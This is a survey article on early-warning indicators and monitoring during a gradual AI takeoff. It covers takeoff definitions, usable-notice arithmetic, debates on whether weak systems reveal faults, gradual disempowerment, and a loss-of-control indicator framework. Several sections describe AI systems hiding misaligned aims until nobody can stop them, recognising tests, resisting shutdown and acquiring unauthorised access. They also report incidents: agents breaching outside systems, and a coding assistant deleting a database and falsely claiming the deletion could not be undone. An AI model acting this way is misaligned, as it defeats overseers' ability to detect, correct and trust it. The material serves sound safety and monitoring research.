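# Early-warning indicators and monitoring during a gradual AI takeoff

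## What a gradual takeoff is and what a warning must achieve

Early-warning monitoring of artificial intelligence (AI) is the practice of watching today's systems, and the companies that build them, for signs of what stronger systems may do wrong. It is most promising if AI becomes very powerful gradually, because people can then study the faults of weaker systems at every stage. The work consists of eight tasks. The first three are to work out which dangers give notice before they do harm, to choose indicators worth watching, and to measure how fast AI is progressing and how much people have come to depend on it. The next two are to record and count the failures of systems already in use, and to collect reports of incidents at the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models. The sixth is to build relationships through which these developers share information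 with outsiders, since much of the evidence is inside the companies. The last two are to diagnose faults, using methods that should still work on stronger systems, and to decide when a signal calls for action. How much warning anyone can expect depends on how well people do all eight.

### Takeoff

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes takeoff roughly as AI's passage from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one, however long that takes. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. AI Impacts notes that the criteria for saying that a takeoff has happened are usually vague.

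*Takeoff speeds*, by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018), calls a takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles within a single year, a definition that can be tested with economic statistics. In a slow takeoff, he also expected an eight-year doubling to come before a two-year one. The four-year doubling has to end before the one-year doubling begins, because any four years that contain a one-year doubling will normally show a doubling too. An economy that grows 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, while doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year and doubling in one year takes 100%. So even in a "slow" takeoff, the world economy would grow faster than it has in living memory, and then speed up again.

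He expects the slow kind because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will have a slightly worse version of very powerful AI first. That version would already transform the world, bringing almost as much growth and military capability as the full version.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued since the 2000s that advanced AI is likely to escape human control, expects a sudden takeoff instead. He and Christiano debated the question in 2021, and the introduction to their exchange, *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, describes both views. In a gradual takeoff, investment and capability grow together without huge jumps. By the time artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, AI has already had a major effect on society and the economy has been growing extremely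 fast for some years. In a sudden takeoff, the arrival of AGI is an abrupt change, and the world may look quite ordinary until then.

### Gradual means continuous

A gradual takeoff is a continuous rise of AI to far beyond human ability, with useful weaker systems at every stage. This definition doesn't set how long the rise takes. The blog post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but so steep that nobody would want to ski down it. The post discusses a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, who expects about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within a year after that. A takeoff of about four years would be gradual, but still shorter than many governments need to pass and enforce a law.

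The more careful claim of continuity is about inputs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which describes the plan of the frontier developer Google DeepMind, relies on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general ability rises fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data. It assumes nothing about how fast ability rises over calendar time. The difference becomes large if AI systems take over AI research, because research effort could then surge and ability could leap within months while still following its old trend relative to effort.

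They support the assumption by noting that large jumps are rare in the history of technologies that many people were trying hard to improve. They also cite test scores. Analysts who extrapolated scores on broad tests to models trained with ten times the computing power were off by up to 20 percentage points. Scores on single tasks do jump, though seldom by more than 50 points, and only a few cases turned up where a model went from guessing to above 90% in one step. This evidence supports continuity for the current way of building AI, but they concede that a sufficiently different method could progress at a different pace. An error of 20 points is also large for anyone trying to predict a particular score.

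Smooth growth can count as either a slow or a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, as an example in a reply under the forum post *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, evidently by Christiano, shows. Suppose that AI can fully replace human work and that its output triples every year, and count human output as 100. World output first doubles within a year when AI goes from 100 to 300, which takes the total from 200 to 400. Four years before that year began, AI produced only about 1, so the total had risen from 101 to 200, and ordinary growth in human output is enough to make that a full doubling. The takeoff is slow, but only just. If AI output instead quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling comes when AI goes from 50 to 200, and the total grew by only about half over the preceding four years. This takeoff is fast by the test, although its curve is just as smooth. The same reply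 raises the probability of a fast takeoff by this definition from 30% to between 40% and 50%, with almost all of it on worlds close to the boundary. People who disagree about whether takeoff will be "fast" or "slow" may therefore expect nearly the same events.

Larsen, in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, a series of short forum notes, finds the definition arbitrary for this sort of reason. He also complains that "slow" brings other beliefs along with it, for instance that people will have woken up to the danger, or that alignment will be much easier. The complaint is fair. A smooth rise can still outrun the people trying to keep up, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states the point as a difference:

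G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI stands for what AI systems can do and C_control for the capacity to control them, both on one fixed scale. The gap G between them widens whenever C_AI grows faster than C_control, even if neither jumps. The paper also cautions that a widening gap may still be small, and that safeguards that began with room to spare may remain adequate for some time.

### Watching weaker systems

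The disagreement goes back at least to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky on a blog. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with each invention building on the last over decades. If that is right, people will live with moderately capable AI for a while before powerful AI arrives. Christiano also expected this intermediate stage, but thought it would be shorter.

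The intermediate stage could let developers find out what goes wrong with weaker systems and fix it before stronger ones arrive. The AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, gives the example of users finding a way round a language model's safeguards. The developer can fix that weakness in the next version. Developers could keep doing this in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one they might have to fix every such weakness before release, because the system could soon be too powerful to modify safely. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a forum post, proposes using each generation of models to help make the next one safe, such as GPT-5 for GPT-6. That would be easier if each generation were only slightly more capable than the last, even if new generations came quickly.

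Developers took up the idea. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI writes that it used to think of AGI as a single moment and therefore treated weak systems with outsized caution, at first withholding its 2019 model GPT-2. It now sees the first AGI as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems, and concludes that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. This view fits OpenAI's commercial interest in releasing models, though the company admits that lessons from earlier models are not definitive for later ones.

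The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) campaigns against the race to superintelligence. Its *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, which gives one staff member's opinion, argues that readers often take "continuous" progress to mean slow and gentle progress, while forecasters mean progress that stays on the trend they would have extrapolated. A predictable upheaval can still be dangerous. Yudkowsky made a related point to Christiano in 2021 with the example of the first nuclear reactor, where an almost-critical pile preceded the critical one by about an hour. Continuity guarantees a forerunner but doesn't determine how far in advance it appears. Writers also dispute whether the worst faults would show in the forerunners and whether institutions would respond, and many cite the covid-19 pandemic on the second question.

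### The basic terms

An early-warning indicator is something observable whose change raises or lowers the probability of a later serious harm while there is still time to act. For a town on a river, one such indicator is the water level at an upstream gauge. It is a leading indicator because it changes before the flood arrives. The number of flooded cellars is a lagging indicator because it changes only once the harm is under way. It can confirm that the gauge was right, but it comes too late to serve as a warning.

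Economic growth, like the cellars, seems to be a late indicator of a takeoff. In the tripling example above, AI accounts for about 1% of world output four years before it equals all human work, and a quarter one year before. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the policy research organisation RAND, instead identifies how far AI systems are speeding up AI research as the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains.

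Lead time is the time between when an indicator could first have been seen and the harm it warns of. If high water takes twelve hours to travel from the gauge to the town, the lead time is twelve hours. Detection delay is the time between an event and when someone able to act learns of it. If the river rises at midnight and the flood warden reads the gauge at 8 a.m., the delay is eight hours, even if an angler saw the water at 1 a.m. but told no one. A false alarm occurs when an indicator fires although the danger is absent, as when a branch jams the gauge and it reads high in a dry week. After a few false alarms, the warden will want to check the river himself before warning anyone.

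An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or breaks a limit that people have set for it. A self-driving car that runs a red light on an empty street has had an incident, even though nobody was hurt. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not, such as when the car heads for a red light and the human in the driving seat brakes just in time.

A trigger is a value of an indicator, set in advance, at which a stated action should follow. For example, a town might shut its floodgates when the water reaches four metres, without first meeting to decide. Sarma and colleagues want AI policy to have triggers tied to observable developments. Their examples are AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, and AI doing more than half of AI research. They argue that if either happens, anyone whose plans assume AGI is far off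 should revise them.

### How much notice is usable

A long lead time can still leave no time to act, because several things have to happen between the first sign and an effective response. Someone able to act must learn of the sign, check that it is real, and decide what to do, and then the response needs time to work. What remains is the usable notice:

usable notice = lead time − detection delay − verification − decision − time for the response to take effect

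In a hypothetical case, AI agents begin to conceal their mistakes in a developer's tests 12 months before agents of that kind will be running equipment where a concealed mistake could kill people. The regulator learns of this after 2.5 months. Repeating the tests to rule out a fluke takes 1 month, and agreeing on a rule takes 2. Operators need another 3 months to install the checks the rule requires.

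12 − 2.5 − 1 − 2 − 3 = 3.5 months

The checks are working after eight and a half months, with three and a half months to spare. If this margin had been negative, the response would have come after the harm, however accurate the warning.

Small changes use up the margin quickly. Sarma and colleagues warn that yearly assessments will be too slow if transformative AI comes in the late 2020s. The calculation supports this, because a sign that appears at a random time waits six months on average for a yearly review, and using 6 months instead of 2.5 reduces the usable notice to zero.

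Faster progress can also use up the margin. If the pace doubles, the twelve months of lead time shrink to six, but the meetings and repeated tests take as long as before, so the checks come 2.5 months late. With these figures, a speed-up of about 40% would eliminate the margin. Shah and colleagues foresee this difficulty and expect that people will need AI to do part of the safety work to notice and react in time.

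The other terms depend partly on preparation. Agreeing on a trigger beforehand can cut most of the two months from the decision, and operators who have the checks ready to install need less than three months. But a record of false alarms makes people verify for longer.

Lead time is harder to estimate, because nobody knows it until the harm happens or fails to happen. If it is equally likely to be six or eighteen months, the average is still twelve and the average usable notice is still 3.5 months, but in half the cases the response arrives 2.5 months too late. A planner therefore needs to know how short the lead time might be, which depends on the danger.

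## Which dangers give notice before they do harm

A gradual takeoff will give useful warning only if three conditions hold: weaker systems show the same faults as stronger ones, the faults appear while people can still undo the damage, and observers recognise them. All three are less likely to hold together than any one is alone. If each had an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, the chance of a useful warning would be about half (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51).

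The strength of the argument also depends on how many faults it has to cover. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, observed that some optimists seemed to think every way a system's aims could depart from its developers' intentions would appear first in a system too weak to do great damage. If there are ten such faults and each independently has a 90% chance of appearing early, the chance that all ten do is only about 35%. One fault that appears without warning could be enough for a disaster, so warnings about the others offer limited reassurance.

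### Whether weak systems share the faults of strong ones

Christiano argues that takeoff will be slow because a slightly worse version of powerful AI will exist first and be almost as useful. This gives some support to the idea that dangers give notice before they do harm, since people would already rely on the worse version and would have commercial reasons to find its faults. The best objection he knew of is that humans and chimpanzees are close relatives, yet only humans do science, so the last step before powerful AI might also bring a sudden jump in ability. He replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science, whereas developers push each system to be as useful as possible. His reply is a better argument for expecting useful abilities early than for expecting faults early, because developers work to bring out useful abilities and nothing in that process makes faults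 appear early too.

In a 2018 conversation with Daniel Filan, when both were graduate students, Rohin Shah argued that if AI improves gradually, the first system to reveal a dangerous ability that tests missed will be the weakest one that has it. Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, expected that system to do very minor damage and thought engineers could switch it off, write a new test and fix the problem before building anything stronger. He added that many of the failures people predict for superintelligence are failures of generalisation, in which a system behaves well in tests and badly in the world. AI researchers face that problem with every system they train, and he thought they were rigorous enough to handle it in systems only slightly stronger than the last.

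Filan answered that tests are less reliable when something is optimising to pass them. The AI system may be doing so, and the developer certainly is, because developers try many variants and keep whichever passes. Suppose a developer builds 100 variants, 90 of them have a hidden fault, and the test catches 80% of the faulty ones. Then 18 faulty variants pass along with the 10 sound ones, so 64% of the variants that pass are faulty, even without any deceit by the system.

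Weak systems also resemble strong ones less when developers change their methods. A new design may do little better than the old one at small scale but gain far more from extra computing power. If a developer then gives it 10,000 times as much, the fixes that worked on the old design may have no equivalent in the new one. Shah answered that a trial run at 100 times the computing power would add only 1% to the cost and would show whether things were going wrong. That is a good answer if developers make the trial run and take the time to study it. The premise therefore depends partly on what developers do, and a company in a race may be reluctant to take those months even when the added cost is trivial.

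### Whether the faults show in time

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it. During takeoff, researchers can experiment on very powerful systems, governments can respond to systems that exist, which is how they tend to regulate, and the public can learn from use how to resist the bad effects. On this view, reaching AGI sooner can make sense if it makes takeoff longer. The leading developer might even do well to use up spare computing power quickly, because a large unused reserve could cause a sudden jump in capabilities later. If a test then revealed a dangerous ability, the few leading companies could agree to slow down.

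The post's two writers did not fully accept this case and listed the points on which it could fail, including the difficulty of alignment and the chance of unavoidable jumps. A reader objected that companies cannot simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. Another gap in the argument is that extra months during takeoff are useful as warning time only if the faults that matter show up in them.

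Shah and Filan discussed inner misalignment, in which training leaves a system with a different goal from the one that the training rewarded. Shah expected that if this was a big problem, researchers would find out within about five years. His rough estimate was that work done before then was worth 10% to 20% as much as the same amount of work done once they had a concrete example. Filan doubted the figures. If they are right, five years of early work equal six months to a year of later work. That is a good reason to wait if researchers would have decades to respond to the fault. If they would have only a year, the early work could add 50% to 100% to what they get done in that year, and waiting looks like a mistake.

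Kokotajlo feared that neither early nor later AI systems would give clear warning. Early systems are too simple to do anything alarming, and people will treat their failures as ordinary product faults, like the crashes of self-driving cars. Later systems may be capable enough to wait before doing harm. Suppose a system has an aim its developers did not intend, and understands its situation well enough to predict that they would retrain it if they found out. Such a system needs only the ability to plan to see that its best strategy is to behave well until nobody can stop it. Its good behaviour is therefore no evidence of good aims.

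Poor concealment should come before good concealment. To hide an aim, a system must detect when people are watching, predict what would alarm them, keep its story consistent and judge its chances of success. In a gradual takeoff, these abilities improve step by step and probably at different rates, so some system should try to hide something and fail. Kokotajlo granted that human society has plenty of criminals who are smart enough to plot but not smart enough to get away with it, but he added that AI might pass through the human range of intelligence quickly.

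The strength of the reply depends on how long the clumsy stage lasts and how often people test systems during it. If each thorough test during that stage has a 10% chance of exposing an attempt, 20 tests have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of exposing at least one, but three tests have only a 27% chance. These figures are optimistic because they treat the tests as independent, and a system that recognizes one test will tend to recognize others like it.

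The clumsy stage might also leave no evidence. A system that judges its chances well may never make the attempt, although one that hides badly will often misjudge its chances too. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns that a system that knows it is being tested might stop showing the worrying behaviour but keep the underlying tendency. Developers could cause this by accident if they train a system not to do the things they catch it doing. The reply therefore gives good reason to expect some botched attempts, but much less reason to expect a long series of them.

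*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) compares a sudden loss of control to the Chilean coup of September 1973. That March, President Salvador Allende's coalition won 44% of the vote, up from 36% in 1970, so the most visible measure of his position was improving while the danger grew unseen. A plain warning came in June, less than three months before the coup, when a tank regiment rose against the government in a clumsy attempt that failed.

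### Whether anyone recognises them

Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke seep into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who feigned indifference responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky concludes that people hold back because they fear looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but once it sounds, everyone knows that everyone else knows, so leaving is no longer embarrassing.

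Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" that no event will give a clear, widely accepted signal that AGI is near. Even the people closest to an invention often misjudge it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. Researchers also can't rely on a feeling that the work has become easy, because companies at the frontier always pay them to do what is still hard. People can also find reasons to discount each impressive feat. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned mostly that chess needs less general intelligence than they had supposed.

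His evidence that experts lack a real model of progress is stronger. He once asked a panel of prominent researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive feat they were very confident nobody would achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. He also cites a survey of 352 researchers whose answers depended heavily on the wording. They gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years, but when asked about every occupation instead, they gave 121 years.

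In "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", Yudkowsky predicted that sceptics would go on pointing out that no AI system could write a computer science paper or hold a sensible conversation. AI systems now do both, and experts still disagree about how near AGI is, so he was right about this. But he picked the examples of Wright and Fermi after the event, so they are weak evidence of how often experts are surprised. More importantly, the essay is about the arrival of AGI. It is easier to agree that a fault has occurred than to agree on when AGI will arrive, because a fault can leave a victim, a bill and a log file. People can also settle in advance what a given reading will mean, which is the purpose of a trigger, and so build some of the common knowledge that a fire alarm creates and smoke does not. Yudkowsky doubted, however, that any two proposals for such a sign would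 agree.

The case against expecting warnings also draws on *Titan*, the submersible that OceanGate used to take paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic*. *If Anyone Builds It* recounts that OceanGate answered critics of the carbon-fibre hull by pointing to sensors that listened to it and measured strain. In January 2018 the director of marine operations, David Lochridge, warned that repeated dives could damage the hull and that monitoring was not enough when the hull could fail within milliseconds. OceanGate fired him. On 15 July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang during an ascent, and the gauges recorded a permanent change in strain, but nobody at the company treated it as an emergency. *Titan* made a few more deep dives without trouble, then imploded on 18 June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

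In OceanGate's case, the fault showed eleven months before the harm, but the company had no theory of which reading was dangerous. According to the page, AI has the same problem, because nobody knows how a system's aims will change as it becomes more capable, or what such a change would look like beforehand. The page mentions laboratory experiments in which researchers induced AI systems to try to kill their operators. Observers could not tell whether the systems were planning or acting out a familiar story about AI.

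The comparison is fair to developers who offer measurement as a substitute for understanding, but less fair to monitoring in general, because a company with a proper limit for the strain gauges would have stopped diving. AI developers can also run thousands of copies of their systems and provoke failures on purpose, which OceanGate could not do with its one working hull. The page's answer would be that humanity gets no second attempt with a superintelligence, so engineers will not be able to learn from the failure as they usually do.

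False alarms make real warnings even harder to recognize. Yudkowsky once thought there was a real possibility that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was being deceptive when it did badly at balancing brackets, but a closer look made this seem unlikely. Genuine warnings can also look trivial. Shah imagined a restaurant chain whose AI cashier starts giving free meals to customers who tell it a sad story. The chain loses millions of dollars within days and takes the system down, but its engineers need months to find the cause. In training, the cashier could influence tips far more than prices, so it came to value a dollar of tips a hundred times as much as a dollar on the bill, and guilty customers tipped well.

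Shah expected safety researchers to see this as an example of a general danger, that a system may keep its abilities in new situations but not its intended goal. Kokotajlo replied that by this standard several warning shots had already happened, such as when an AI system learned to drive a game boat in circles collecting bonuses instead of finishing the race. Shah thought that case was influential, but he usually reserved "warning shot" for events with a significant economic cost. Their exchange suggests that specialists can recognise a fault years before it does enough economic damage to persuade anyone else.

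### Decisive and accumulative risk

The dangers discussed so far come from a fault in a particular system. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, separates dangers of this kind from others that build up. An existential risk threatens human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's prospects. She calls it decisive if it takes the form of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, and accumulative if smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger, perhaps a modest one, causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares accumulative risk to a frog in slowly heating water and to the build-up of greenhouse gases.

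Her example is a fictional world of 2040 in which people use AI throughout daily life. Fabricated news and images have made public debate nearly impossible, attackers exploit household devices, surveillance has spread to democracies, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each of these problems makes the others harder to deal with. A public that trusts no source of information, for instance, will struggle to agree on a response to unemployment.

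A decisive risk may show no signs in time, while an accumulative risk shows many signs for years, each of which looks like a local problem that belongs to somebody else. Kasirzadeh also allows for partial recoveries, so an indicator may improve for a while as the general trend worsens. Because the collapse comes at a threshold, a steady decline in some measure doesn't show how close the collapse is. She leaves setting such thresholds to other work, but says it should draw on risk assessment, past trends and expert opinion, with regular updates.

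Chin offers the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 as a precedent. A single large sell order and the trading algorithms that reacted to it erased almost $1 trillion of market value before prices rebounded, all in under half an hour. Automated trading had spread over years, so anyone tracking it had years of notice that such a crash was possible, although price movements gave only minutes of warning. Because the market recovered, the case illustrates a sudden breakdown after a slow build-up but provides no evidence about permanent loss.

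### Slow loss of human influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a danger that could arise without a collapse or an AI system that schemes against people. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well because people steer them on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work, which gives them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI does the work instead, that dependence disappears, and deliberate steering weakens with it. A state funded by taxes on AI companies needs its citizens' consent less. Kulveit and colleagues point to oil states, which can be less responsive to their citizens because they don't rely on taxing them.

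People could lose economic influence while getting richer. The share of US output that pays for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. If it halved over 30 years while the economy grew 5% a year, output would end up 4.3 times as large, and workers together would earn about 2.2 times as much as before. Most people would be richer every decade, and the wage statistics would give no cause for alarm. Meanwhile, the share of spending that reflects human wants would shrink, and threatening to strike would give workers less bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similarly hidden loss of influence in politics, in which crime and petty corruption fall, services improve and elections continue, while officials rely on AI systems to draft the laws and to tell them what the law is.

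"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that people would not necessarily notice a gradual loss of human influence and stop it. The economy, culture and the state affect one another. Companies that gain from replacing workers can spend the gains on lobbying and shaping opinion, and the obvious remedies have side effects. If the state supports people whom AI has displaced, they come to depend on the state just as it depends less on them. Strikes, tax shortfalls and soldiers who refuse orders have also given governments warnings they could not ignore. Governments that can do without workers, taxpayers and soldiers can ignore them, so people lose part of the warning system along with the influence it protected.

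It is therefore doubtful that people could still reverse the damage from gradual disempowerment when the signs appear, even with decades of notice. They could reverse each step when they take it, but they have a reason to take it, and by the time they object they may lack the means. The scenario itself is also open to question. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, points out that such accounts combine gradual disempowerment with uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalls, or if law reserves certain decisions to people, disempowerment could stop partway.

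### Five dangers compared

The table applies the three premises to five dangers. The entries on notice are rough judgements, and they assume that somebody is looking.

| Danger | What shows first | Notice to expect | What could mask it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by people | Tests in which a model helps with steps of an attack; small real attacks | Months or more if the attack needs laboratory work; perhaps none if it is purely digital | Attackers hide their preparations; tests measure ability and miss intent |
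| Accidents by autonomous agents | Minor breaches of task limits; near misses | Often long, if people extend the agents' powers gradually | Each breach looks like a separate bug; companies fix it quietly |
| Concealed misalignment | Clumsy deception; different behaviour under observation | The length of the clumsy stage, which nobody knows; possibly none | Systems recognise tests; training removes the symptom and leaves the cause |
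| Runaway automation of AI research | A rising share of research work that AI does | Years for the trend, perhaps months for the last stretch | Developers keep the figures private; progress looks ordinary until late |
| Slow loss of human influence | Falling human shares of income and of decisions | Years to decades, without a clear moment to act | Growth, better services and elections that continue |

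Whether misuse gives notice depends largely on whether the attacker has to do anything physical. The 2001 anthrax attacks, which Chin uses as a precedent, killed five people and sickened 17 others. The perpetrator had to grow, harvest and dry spores with sophisticated equipment, and each of these steps takes time and may leave traces. A cyberattack can skip them. Stuxnet, a software worm, reportedly put about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges out of use.

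The same contrast sets a limit on how fast a very capable AI system could develop a new weapon. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models research as a search in which an agent tests one idea after another. Intelligence, β, is the chance that the agent goes straight to a good idea. Otherwise it picks at random, and a fraction r of the available ideas are good. The chance of picking a good one is

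π = β + (1 − β) r

If a tenth of the ideas are good, an agent with intelligence β = 0.9 picks a good one 91% of the time, and an agent with β = 0.1 does so 19% of the time. The first agent is therefore about 4.8 times as fast. As good ideas become rarer, its advantage rises towards 9, the ratio of the two intelligence levels. Greater intelligence does not shorten each test. In Luuk's simulations, even an agent that always picked a good idea needed 902 units of time when tests were slow and physical, compared with 9.4 when they were digital.

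That gap of about 95 times comes mostly from Luuk's assumption that a physical test takes 100 times as long. The model also doesn't let a cleverer agent design more informative tests or run many at once. It still supports the view that physical bottlenecks lengthen notice, though Luuk accepts that they give little protection in digital domains. Compulsory approvals can add some delay there, and in the digital simulations they cut the cleverer agent's advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

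Accidents by autonomous agents look like the danger most likely to give warning, and the incidents of 2026 support this. That July, agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as the evaluation group METR later reported. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. These incidents support the premise that faults can appear while people can still contain the damage. They only partly support the premise that people will recognise those faults, because Hugging Face disclosed the attack within days, but Anthropic's breaches went back to April. Nobody can yet check whether stronger systems will fail in the same way. The incidents also provide no evidence about whether concealed misalignment or the slow loss of human influence would give warning. Any list of incidents includes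 only those that somebody discovered, so it cannot show how many systems successfully hid a fault.

Runaway automation of AI research is a danger because it can shorten the notice for all the others. Suppose AI does a fraction f of the research work in negligible time and people do the rest at their usual speed. Research then goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. At f = 50% the pace has only doubled, which an outsider could mistake for an unusually productive year. At 90% it is ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. Slow experiments and limited computing power would hold the real figures well below these, but most of the acceleration still comes as AI takes over the last of the work. AI's share of the work rises long before the pace of progress looks unusual, but at first only the developers can see that share.

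## Choosing indicators that are worth watching

The table of dangers gave one or two early signs for each, such as clumsy deception or a rising share of research work done by AI. A monitoring team that finds signs this way, by thinking about one danger at a time, will miss those that nobody thought of and spend effort on others that would not change its mind. Researchers have tried at least four more systematic methods: asking experts what AI still cannot do, sorting the misbehaviour that people have already observed, scoring models on tests, and asking forecasters which events would change their forecasts.

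### Canaries

Coal miners took canaries underground because foul air would overcome the birds before it overcame the men. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2024) look for a similar warning sign in AI research, an ability whose arrival shows that many others are about to become possible. Their method, which goes back to *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), begins with an event that somebody already worries about. One example is high-level machine intelligence, which they define as AI that matches an average adult on the mental abilities needed for economically relevant tasks.

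Researchers first interview experts from several fields about what stands between today's AI and that event. They don't ask for dates, because such surveys show wide disagreement but not its causes. A machine learning researcher describes what her everyday methods cannot do, and a psychologist describes human abilities that machines lack. Each limitation becomes a milestone. For example, if an expert says that AI systems cannot keep learning after training, continual learning becomes a milestone.

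Next, the experts draw arrows between the milestones. An arrow from A to B means progress on A allows further progress on B. For example, a system may have to handle abstract concepts before it can account for things it cannot observe, and it may need that second ability to reason about causes. The experts can draw separate maps and merge them with a mediator's help, or draw one map together and vote where they disagree. The canaries are the milestones with many outgoing arrows and any bottleneck on the way to an important later milestone.

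Cremer and Whittlestone illustrate the method without carrying it out in full. They took their milestones for high-level machine intelligence from Cremer's earlier interviews with 25 experts in computer science, cognitive science, neuroscience and other fields, but they drew the arrows between the milestones on their own. They identify three candidate canaries. The first is the ability to form abstract representations that keep separate things separate, which they expect to support grammar, mathematical reasoning and flexible memory. The second is flexible memory itself, because it should allow a system to learn continually and revise old interpretations. The third is the ability to posit things that a scene does not show, such as somebody's intentions.

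Language models have since become good at grammar and a lot of mathematics, both of which the map places downstream of abstract representations. So either the models acquired such representations or the map's arrows were wrong. It is hard to tell which, because the candidate indicator is defined as an ability, with no test to measure it.

Cremer and Whittlestone accept that only a trial, with forecasts tracked over years, can show how accurate the method is. They favour a low threshold for listing a milestone because they would rather watch too many canaries than miss one. They also admit that a good map of which advances make others possible could help developers reach the milestones sooner. The method seems most useful for deciding, years ahead, which lines of research to monitor, and for giving the public something concrete to debate before a technology arrives. It is much less useful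 for finding faults, since canaries indicate what AI systems will soon be able to do, not whether they will misbehave.

### Indications and warning

Intelligence services have a similar problem when they have to infer a hostile army's plans from its movements. During the Cold War, American analysts listed what an enemy would probably do before attacking, such as building up equipment, and then looked for evidence of it. This method is known as indications and warning. In *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, apply it to AI systems that escape human control.

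An indicator here is a behaviour that could signal progress towards a loss of control if an AI system showed it. An indication is documented evidence that a system has shown it. The seven indicators come from four closed meetings of frontier developers, safety researchers, academics and policy experts between April and October 2025, and from follow-up interviews and two crisis simulations.

| Indicator | What the AI system does | What could reveal it |
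|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursues an aim its developers did not intend while appearing to follow theirs | Missing or inconsistent records of its reasoning; invented justifications |
| Manipulation | Finds and exploits vulnerable users or weak oversight | Behaviour that varies with how susceptible the user is |
| Deception | Creates false beliefs by misstatement or omission | Different answers in tests and in real use, or to different kinds of user |
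| Self-preservation | Avoids shutdown, correction or replacement | Concealed errors; a return to old behaviour after a safety update |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtains access, data or human help beyond its limits | Unexpected network connections; unusual requests for permissions |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training | Good results in training but failure in new settings; tasks completed by harmful means |
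| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually loses its good conduct over updates and use | Unlogged changes to the model; slow decline in truthfulness |

Some of these are much easier to establish than others. A log records an unexpected network connection, but identifying scheming requires inferring an aim. In 2025, a coding assistant deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, created over 4,000 fake user records and wrongly claimed that nobody could undo the deletion. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count this as deception, self-preservation and scheming because, they argue, the assistant recognised that people would step in if they saw the error. The false records and the false claim are facts, but it is an interpretation that the assistant foresaw an intervention and meant to prevent it. A language model can produce a plausible false explanation without any such plan.

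They also propose a severity scale with five warning levels above a level 0 of normal operation. At level 1, the signs come only from research and controlled tests. Level 2 means isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator, and level 3 means consistent patterns across different deployments. Their summary of level 4 lists widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, controls have failed and harm is occurring on a large scale.

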